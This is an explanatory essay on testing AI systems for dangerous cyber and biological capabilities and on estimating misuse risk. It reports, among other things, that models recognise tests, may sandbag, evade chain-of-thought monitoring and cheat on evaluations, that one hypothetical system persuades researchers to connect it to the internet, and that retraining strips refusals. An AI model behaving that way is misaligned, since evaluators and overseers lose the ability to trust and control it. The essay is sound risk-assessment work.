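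An attack that works one time in twenty is a serious threat if the attacker can keep trying, even though an office assistant with that success rate would be useless. To rule out, with reasonable confidence, a success rate above one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 attempts that all fail. That may be affordable for a computer simulation at a few hundred dollars a run. A laboratory trial of that size would need 39 times as many people in its AI group as Hong and colleagues had.

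Retries matter even more when a task has several steps. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all five on the first attempt is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, about 33%. If the attacker can try each step up to three times, the chance of failing a given step falls to 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%, and the chance of completing the attack rises to 0.992<sup>5</sup>, about 96%. A test that allows only one attempt at each step could therefore greatly underestimate what a patient attacker could do.

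The second figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which is false if the attacker keeps failing because it lacks a necessary skill. The second is that failed attempts have no consequences. If half of them alerted a defender who ended the attack, the chance of finishing would be about 55%. This is one reason a test range without defenders can exaggerate the threat to a well-guarded network.

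Long chains of steps can also make progress look sudden. If all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of them to finish 3 runs in 10, and at about 98% to finish 6 in 10. A small gain in reliability is enough to double the number of completed attacks. (With only ten runs each, luck could also account for much of the difference between the April and May results.)

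The choice of test also affects how large an advance appears. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The first comparison suggests a large improvement, while the second, taken alone, could suggest that the older model had almost no relevant ability.

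### Why a dangerous model can look safe

Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. Drawing it out is called elicitation, and it includes writing good instructions, providing suitable tools and allowing enough computing time. For one set of cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare results over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. AISI reported in May 2026 that without the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. On the ranges, which allow up to 100 million tokens, the testers expected a higher limit to improve performance further.

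Weak elicitation also affected the laboratory trial, where many participants struggled to get accurate answers and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. An estimate of what an untrained person would achieve alone should include these difficulties, but they make the result too low as an estimate of what the models could contribute when used by skilled people. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling even its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling".

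**Models that recognise tests** may behave differently in them than in real use. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had run a software agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off environment on its research platform and had tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

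A model that recognises a capability test can deliberately underperform on it, but it can also perform at full ability, so recognition alone doesn't make the score too low. Recognition is a more immediate problem for tests of tendencies, since a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test gives little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, would be harder to detect than poor elicitation because the model would be working against the testers. A model might do this if its training had taught it, intentionally or not, that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions. Testers can look for strange patterns, such as a model failing easy questions but answering harder ones. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score rises more than such brief training could explain, the model probably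 already had the ability.

There is little evidence that released models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on dangerous-capability tests. Researchers do take the possibility seriously, and in December 2025 AISI published the results of an exercise comparing ten methods of detecting it. When GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on some biology tests dropped slightly, thezvi raised sandbagging as a worry, but small drops also have ordinary causes. Detection may become harder, because testers often look for signs of intent in the text a model writes as it works through a problem, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

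### Why a harmless model can look dangerous

Tests can also give false alarms. Leading models already outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, but Hong and colleagues saw no clear increase in the number of novices who completed the core laboratory work. A high score once suggested unusual ability, but many models now achieve one, so it does little to distinguish a model that could help make a weapon from one that can only reproduce textbook knowledge.

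Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's cyber set every time, so those tasks could no longer measure how much further its ability extended. Testers can't use a saturated test to rule out more dangerous capabilities, but a perfect score on it doesn't prove that a model is dangerous or can do every harder task.

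Unrealistic tests can mislead in a similar way. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the best result on "The Last Ones", a weakly defended network, in a comparison described in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It then failed every attempt at Zero Energy, where the defences were stronger. British officials who tried the models in government cyber-defence warned in *When AI leaves the lab* that performance in artificial environments gives a limited understanding of real-world use.

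Cheating also inflates scores. A model may find the answer in a file that the testers left exposed, or exploit a fault in the scoring program, without doing the task. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore need to read the record of a run before they count it as a success. Some cheating does reveal a real skill, such as breaking into the scoring system, but it may not be the skill the test was meant to measure.

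A test can also understate a capability. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, the range that includes industrial systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness against industrial equipment. A newer version completed the range a few weeks later.

### When nobody can rule the capability out

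A single genuine success shows that a model can do the test task under the test conditions. Several successes show that it can do so reliably. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts on Zero Energy, which implies a true success rate of at least 78% by the same 95% standard as before. Failure is much harder to interpret, because it shows only that particular testers did not find the ability with their instructions, tools and budget. Someone else may later find it in the same model.

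When a model succeeds at a safe substitute for a catastrophic task, testers can be confident that it is good at the substitute. They may still be unsure whether it could help someone complete the real task, because that person would face defenders and would not be supplied with a laboratory.

Testers can most easily support the claim that a model lacks the capability when it fails, by a wide margin and after serious elicitation, at something that every version of the dangerous task would require. A model that cannot keep track of a simple experiment is unlikely to guide a novice through a much more complicated one. Such failures become rarer as models improve. Once a model passes a limit eval, no practical test can show that it lacks the capability. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it and introduce the safeguards they had planned,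 even costly ones.

The developers that added safeguards against weapons misuse in 2025 were acting on this principle. Later tests may show whether such caution was justified. For example, AISI's results on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's judgement that its models had crossed its Critical threshold for cyber capability, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

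A false alarm does fairly little harm if it leads only to stronger filters and closer monitoring, but under a complete bar on release the public could lose a useful model because the available tests were too crude to clear it. The principle also gives developers a reason to run only easy tests and cite the model's failures, because thorough testing is more likely to find something they cannot dismiss. A strict bar would therefore have to specify which tests a developer must run, and how much effort it must put into elicitation, before a failure can count in the model's favour.

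## Does a system become more dangerous once it is released?

A test before release measures what a model can do with the instructions, tools and budget its testers chose. After release, far more people make those choices. The danger to the public can therefore rise even if the model and its destructive capability stay the same, and it can fall as people learn to defend themselves.

### What a system can do now and what it could do later

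*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the testing organisation Apollo Research, sorts a system's capabilities by the affordances they depend on.

- Contextual capabilities are what the system can do right now, with the affordances it already has. A chatbot with no internet connection can't browse the web.
- Reachable capabilities also include what the system could do with affordances it could obtain for itself. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse, it can find an online calculator.
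- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances at all. A model that sits on a disk and that nobody has loaded keeps all its absolute capabilities, though it can't use any of them.

A strict rule about what a system "could" do concerns its absolute capabilities. Testers mostly observe contextual ones, because they see only what the model does in the setting they built. They can add tools and better instructions, but they can't test the model with every tool somebody may build next year. A model may also be able to do more in a test than in real use, for example when testers switch off its safeguards or supply a laboratory.

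Reachable capabilities matter most when a system acts on its own initiative. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only contact with the world is a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. If it could persuade them to connect it to the internet, its reachable capabilities would be large even though its contextual capabilities were small, and it might do so before any release.

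### More users and more attempts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries about biological attacks in large part because of how many people will have access to powerful models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that such models lend intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average. If many of these people have an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it, according to a passage quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* He would bet against an attack happening immediately once the means are widely available, but he sees a serious risk when the chances are "added up across millions of people and a few years of time", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

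One objection is that many people already have the skills and almost none of them attack. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. This record is more reassuring about trained biologists than about the disturbed, unskilled people Amodei has in mind, who are unlikely ever to finish a doctorate. Amodei also assumes that a model would give these people an easy way to kill, but the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear sign that the models of that time did.

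Some violent groups use released models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who described using leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and improve their own security. None of the reported uses has come near a catastrophic scale.

A rare success becomes likely if enough people try. If each harmful attempt made with a model's help has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>.

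| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

A released model could face 10,000 malicious attempts even if very few of its users are malicious. If 100 million people use it and one in a million wants to cause mass death, those 100 people would reach that total by trying 100 times each. Among 1,000 vetted customers there would probably be no such person. These figures are invented because nobody knows the real ones. By the rule of thumb for trials with no successes, testers would need about 30,000 failed attempts in a row to rule out a danger that appears once in 10,000 attempts.

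As with repeated tries at a single step, these figures are too high if the same obstacle, such as a missing material, stops every attempt. Making many attempts can also be expensive, slow or easy to detect. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimated that one of OpenAI's models would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. A well-funded attacker could make that many tries while searching published code for flaws on private machines, but doing so on a live network would probably expose the attacker. In a laboratory, a single try can take weeks. The argument from many attempts is therefore strongest for attacks that people can rehearse in private on a computer.

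### Tools, training and copies

The same users can also get more from a model as time passes. Programmers write software, known as scaffolding, that feeds a model's output back to it or to other models so that together they can plan, act and check their work. New instructions can also make a model more capable, because models can learn from the text they are given. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model with no hacking ability of its own that gains some when its instructions include the manual for a hacking program.

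New tools can have a similar effect in biology. Specialised programs already predict the structure of proteins and help to design new ones, but they are hard for people outside the field to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, struggled to understand one program's results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, expects AI agents will soon run collections of these programs and explain the results in plain language. A model that looked harmless when its developer tested it alone could then become more dangerous without being changed.

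Further training changes what the model itself can do. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the computation used in its original training. Some developers let customers retrain models on the company's servers, so a malicious customer could add abilities that the original tests did not measure.

Users also find ways around safeguards, and others can copy a trick until the developer blocks it. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The plans included mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electricity grid. Safeguards on some of the most widely used models therefore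 still fail. But the test produced only plans, and a bombing would be far smaller than a global catastrophe.

One person can also run many copies of a model at once. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of software vulnerabilities. This single benchmark result doesn't show what thousands of copies could do. But copies make repeated attempts much cheaper, so one person with enough money for computing might make all 10,000 tries in the example. Copies help less where the attack needs laboratory work or other physical labour.

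### When the release cannot be undone

A developer can respond to each of these changes while the model runs on its own servers, but not once the weights are public. Anyone who kept a copy can then apply every later improvement in scaffolding, training methods and hardware, so the decision to publish rests on an uncertain prediction of what people will be able to do with the model for years.

In an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, computer scientist Stephen Casper says retraining an open model to remove its safeguards or sharpen its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most. Many people don't need to retrain a model themselves. Casper says a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, turns up about 15,000 models that somebody has already retrained not to refuse requests.

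**OpenAI's test of harmful retraining.** Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it by retraining it. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which gives little idea of what an altered version would do. The researchers instead acted as an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build such a model from scratch.

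The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to do well in biology using a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges, using 264 exercises from capture-the-flag competitions.

For comparison, the researchers used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run further tests on some of the models.

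| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Retrained gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
| Biology, SecureBio's tests | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Hacking | Worse on every test | No comparison |

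The biology version still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved, and it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold even after this training, and OpenAI released it.

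This method comes much closer to measuring absolute capabilities than testing the released version, but it still gives only an estimate. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialised training data and used simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get further. OpenAI was also judging its own product. But the researchers did not retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous compared with them than it was.

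If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little risk, but together the releases may still push open models past a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this weakness in comparing a model with its rivals. They recommend judging the absolute risk as well as the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing technology already makes possible.

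Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data makes a model harder to retrain for harmful use than teaching it to refuse does. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used keywords to find biology texts that could serve both research and weapons, and their strictest filter removed about 8% of all training documents. The filtered models did much worse on harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but their other abilities did not suffer.

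The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted this attack after 10,000 steps. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after the main training.

The protection is far from complete. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Another technique, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, blocked this, but no defence held when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied it with such text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little when a person could run the same search. They also concede that 10,000 steps of retraining is not very many, and the attack took only about 17 hours on two powerful processors. Good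 training data may be harder to get than computing power, since the harmless dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. That cost might stop a lone attacker but would be unlikely to stop a state.

It is also unclear how well the method works on larger models, which might infer some of the missing knowledge from general science. The gpt-oss study gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without the cut. Halving the material may be too little to make a difference.

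In 2026 Chinese developers began to apply the approach to hacking. Moonshot removed data related to cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept its general programming skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody had independently checked the result. The model still did better than its predecessor, so removing the data seems to have slowed the growth of its hacking ability without reversing it, perhaps because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

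Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent also reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that in December DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its weights.

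### How the danger can shrink

The people who fix security flaws can find them with the same models that attackers use. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI's researchers had used it to discover 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun to release fixes, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI also sent the maintainers of the Linux operating system 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. Once a computer has installed the fix for a flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw against it, however good their model is.

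Wider access can extend this benefit. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But GPT-6 Cyber also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. An attacker with a similar model could find some of these flaws before most users had protected their machines.

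Monitoring also reduces the danger while a model stays on its developer's servers. In the earlier example, 100 malicious people made 100 attempts each and had a 63% chance of at least one success. If the developer banned each of them after five attempts, the total would fall to 500 attempts and the chance to about 5%. Casper thinks the best monitoring systems now miss very few harmful actions. But a banned user can open another account or switch to an open model that nobody monitors. People may discover misuse of an open model only by investigating what happened to its victims. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

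Society adapts in other ways too. Companies that expect more attacks can back up their data and separate their most important systems from the rest. Suppliers of made-to-order DNA can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Casper expects highly capable open models to cause a shock in cybersecurity, but he doesn't expect it to last forever.

Recovery is likely to be faster from a software attack than from a biological one, because programmers can write a repair once, test it quickly and send it to millions of machines, then send another if it doesn't work. A vaccine needs trials and factories, and somebody has to give it to each person, while the disease spreads by itself. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes Amodei describing this as an asymmetry between attack and defence. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about a year after the outbreak began, which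 was exceptionally quick.

Defenders of computer networks also learn from constant attacks, most of them small. Society can't count on learning to handle engineered epidemics this way, because the first one to spread widely might be a global catastrophe.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Screening DNA orders, stockpiling masks and cleaning indoor air can begin before an attack and would work against many diseases. Some software is very hard to repair. Power stations and water plants often run old equipment that their operators rarely update, because updating it can mean shutting it down. Failures in these systems could cause mass deaths, so the quick repair of a web browser is weak evidence of how soon the most dangerous targets would be safe.

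A model that is good at hacking may raise the danger for some months after release and then lower it, at least for well-maintained computer systems. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, there is much less reason to expect the danger to fall in time.

### Which releases might lead to the first large attack

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published an attempt to answer this question, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine that a large attack has already happened and work out which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. They make nine predictions that later events could prove wrong. Their threshold for a large attack is much the same as the one in California's law.

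Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the attacker would probably use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. Developers of closed models can combine training, filters and monitoring into a strong defence, but some don't, and developers of open models have few reliable safeguards available. He thinks the risk may become credible within a year or two, if it isn't already. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks than about hacking, because there is less open research on them.

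This prediction is an informed judgement about an event that hasn't happened. It covers open models and poorly protected closed ones, which together make up most of what is available, so it mainly excludes the best-protected closed models. Even that exclusion is open to question, because four leading companies' models helped to plan attacks in the Government Accountability Office's test. Those models could be classed as poorly protected in the relevant respect, but that would make the prediction harder to prove wrong. Setting a standard for good protection in advance would make the prediction more useful.

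The prediction also concerns attacks millions of times smaller than a global catastrophe. But attackers might use the same method for a much larger attack if the models were capable enough. A first attack with an altered open model would be strong evidence that release can matter as much as capability.

### What to assess before release, and when to repeat it

An assessment should describe the system people will be able to assemble after release, which may be quite different from the one the developer plans to ship. For a model on the developer's servers, that means testing it with the tools customers will have, with safeguards both on and off, then estimating how many malicious people will have access and how many attempts they could make before somebody stopped them. Newman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety to leave room for improvements in scaffolding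 that testers can't foresee.

Before a model's weights are released openly, the assessment has to come as close as possible to measuring the system's absolute capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, among the priorities before such a release. Outside testers need access and time to do this work, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that they often get little of either.

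Sharkey and colleagues go further and say that nobody should publish a model's weights without showing that the risks are small enough. This standard is hard to meet if, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) suggests, evaluations are better at revealing danger than at providing assurance of safety.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances, including through changes to its instructions or to the databases it can search. This principle and the ways a system can become more dangerous suggest repeating an assessment on several occasions.

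| Change | What the developer needs to test again |
|---|---|
| More users or a more open step of release | Whether safeguards hold against more people and more attempts |
| New tools, databases or permissions | What the model can do with them |
| Further training, or letting customers retrain the model | The capabilities themselves, and whether the model still refuses |
| A new way around the safeguards | What the model does when someone uses it |
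| Better scaffolding or tools made by others | Whether earlier failures were due to weak elicitation |

The last of these can happen without the developer doing anything, so the developer also needs to repeat the tests at regular intervals. If the results are bad, the developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. If the model's weights are public, the developer can only use the results to warn defenders and to help decide about the next release.

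## How is a capability turned into a risk, and how much risk is too much?

Tests can show what people would be able to do with a system after its release, but not how many of them would try or how many deaths would follow. Analysts of misuse combine these quantities in a simple formula. The expected number of deaths in a year equals

people with access × share who try × share of attempts that succeed × deaths per success.

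"Expected" means an average weighted by probability. A 1% chance of a million deaths counts as 10,000 expected deaths, although in most years nobody would die.

A system's destructive capability mainly affects the third term. The first depends on how widely the developer releases the system, the second on human motives, and the fourth on both the weapon and society's defences. Someone who bars release based on capability alone either ignores the other three terms or assumes they will always be high.

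### A worked case

Suppose that 1,000 people have the means to attempt a biological attack, that 1% of them try in any year, and that 0.1% of attempts succeed. (All figures in this example are invented.) That makes ten attempts and an average of 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. If a developer then releases a system that raises the success rate to 0.5%, the average rises to 0.05 successful attacks a year, 0.04 of which are due to the system. If each successful attack kills a million people, the release adds 40,000 expected deaths a year.

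The release adds 40,000 expected deaths a year to the 10,000 expected without it. Koessler and colleagues, citing *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), recommend that limits on existing dangers such as cyberattacks should usually count only the marginal risk, which here is the 40,000. Otherwise the developer would take the blame for attacks that people could carry out without its system. They also recommend measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Making an attack five times as likely to succeed is alarming in the worked case, but it would hardly matter if the original rate were one success in ten million years.

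The result depends heavily on the baseline. If a rival's system had already raised the success rate to 0.4%, the same release would add only 0.01 attacks a year, or 10,000 expected deaths. Koessler and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the baseline should include AI systems already in use, and whether a company may count its own. They also warn against including systems that rivals are expected to release, since each company could then justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will.

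The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to measure marginal risk before a release. The developer gave novices five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, relying solely on either an early version of its model Beam or the existing model Kimi K3. Aliases hid which model each person had. The trial was small, and its results included a large outlier and were not statistically significant. The developer still concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it could show at most which model helps more, and no participants worked without a model.

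### How wide the answer becomes

Each input in the worked example could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Because the formula multiplies the inputs, a tenfold error in one makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten, and two such errors in the same direction make it wrong by a factor of a hundred.

| Number of inputs wrong by a factor of ten, all in the same direction | Added deaths a year if the inputs should be lower | Added deaths a year if they should be higher |
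|---|---|---|
| One | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Two | 400 | 4 million |
| Three | 40 | 40 million |
| All four | 4 | 400 million |

(When the success rate changes, it changes both with and without the system.)

History rules out the top of this range. The assumptions behind 400 million imply ten successful attacks a year even without the system, but Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that no terrorist has deliberately caused an epidemic. Fifty years without such an attack would suggest a rate below about 6% a year, by the rule of thumb for trials with no successes. A system that made success five times as likely would then add at most 0.24 successful attacks a year. This check limits the product of the first three terms but doesn't determine any one of them, and it works only while the past is a good guide to how many people try.

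The four guesses are also unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that each guess is right to within a factor of ten either way, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The analyst can then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each guess, calculates the deaths per year, and repeats this thousands of times. About 90% of the results would lie between 400 and 4 million deaths a year. The average of all the results would be about 2 million, fifty times the original estimate of 40,000, because a few very high results account for most of the total.

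The deaths per attack can have the same effect. If one in a hundred of the added attacks killed 10% of humanity, those attacks would add 328,000 expected deaths a year, eight times as many as all the others combined. A global catastrophe can therefore account for most of the expected deaths even when it is a rare outcome, and it is the outcome with the least evidence.

### What experts and forecasters predict

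Another approach is to ask informed people to estimate the final probability. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the largest study of this kind when it appeared. They surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The survey covered how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities would change that probability.

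In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this well until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

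This doesn't show that the risk had already reached 1.5%. Experts who imagine AI passing that test may also imagine it improving in many other ways, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of that one skill. When the institute later asked a panel of 77 people a similar question, the median answer was again 0.3%, although AI had passed the test by then.

In the study's scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if developers had to keep the weights of their most advanced models closed and protect those models against jailbreaks, and if suppliers of made-to-order DNA had to screen customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This supports the weaker rule, under which safeguards can make a release acceptable, but it gives little support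 to releasing open weights, because the safeguards included keeping weights closed. The lower estimate also assumes DNA screening, which a developer can't impose on its own.

Researchers could check the later panel's predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how novices would do in the 2025 laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. Knowing the laboratory work well apparently didn't help people judge how novices would do at it, though the groups of forecasters were small.

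After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median for all 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question covered both laboratory accidents and attacks, and counted outbreaks that killed 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. In the first survey, a quarter of the panel had answered 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers differed by a factor of 200.

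Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what they would predict if a future trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the internet group. The median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double, whereas the simple formula would multiply the risk by five. The forecasters probably reasoned that novices are only some of the potential attackers and that laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles attackers face.

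All these forecasts concern epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. A global catastrophe, in which 10% of humanity dies, would kill 8,200 times that minimum. The forecasts are useful for judging whether a capability or a safeguard makes a large difference, but they contain no estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe.

### Building an estimate from its parts

Righetti estimates each part separately for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. He considers about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. For each group, he estimates how many could make a virus, how many would try and how many the authorities would stop. He then estimates the chance that a release leads to at least 10,000 deaths, and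 the likely death toll if it does.

He compares today's baseline with a future in which AI coaches people through laboratory work and planning an attack. To count as a laboratory coach, the AI would have to enable an additional 10% of people with bachelor's degrees to make an influenza virus.

| Estimate | Baseline (90% range) | With AI coaching and no safeguards (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
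| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti thinks biologists are more likely to try than the less expert people whom AI would make capable. He still assumes that having AI doubles the share of less expert people who try. A person is more likely to begin work on a weapon if they expect it to take three months with a 20% chance of success than if they expect it to take a year with a 1% chance. Capability can therefore raise the second term of the formula as well as the third.

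The share who try is the hardest part to estimate. For comparison, Righetti uses publicly listed attempts by Americans to assassinate their president, about one a year for every ten million people. But public records miss plots that the police stopped quietly or the plotters abandoned. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, while some experts he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. He suggests that government agencies with access to private information could make better estimates.

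He bases his death toll on natural epidemics. Most of the historical estimates he uses imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but this falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million. His own range for a single attack stops at 10 million deaths. The calculation is therefore very informative about epidemics on the scale of COVID-19, but of little use for assessing a global catastrophe.

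Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's result. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers had the same scarce evidence.

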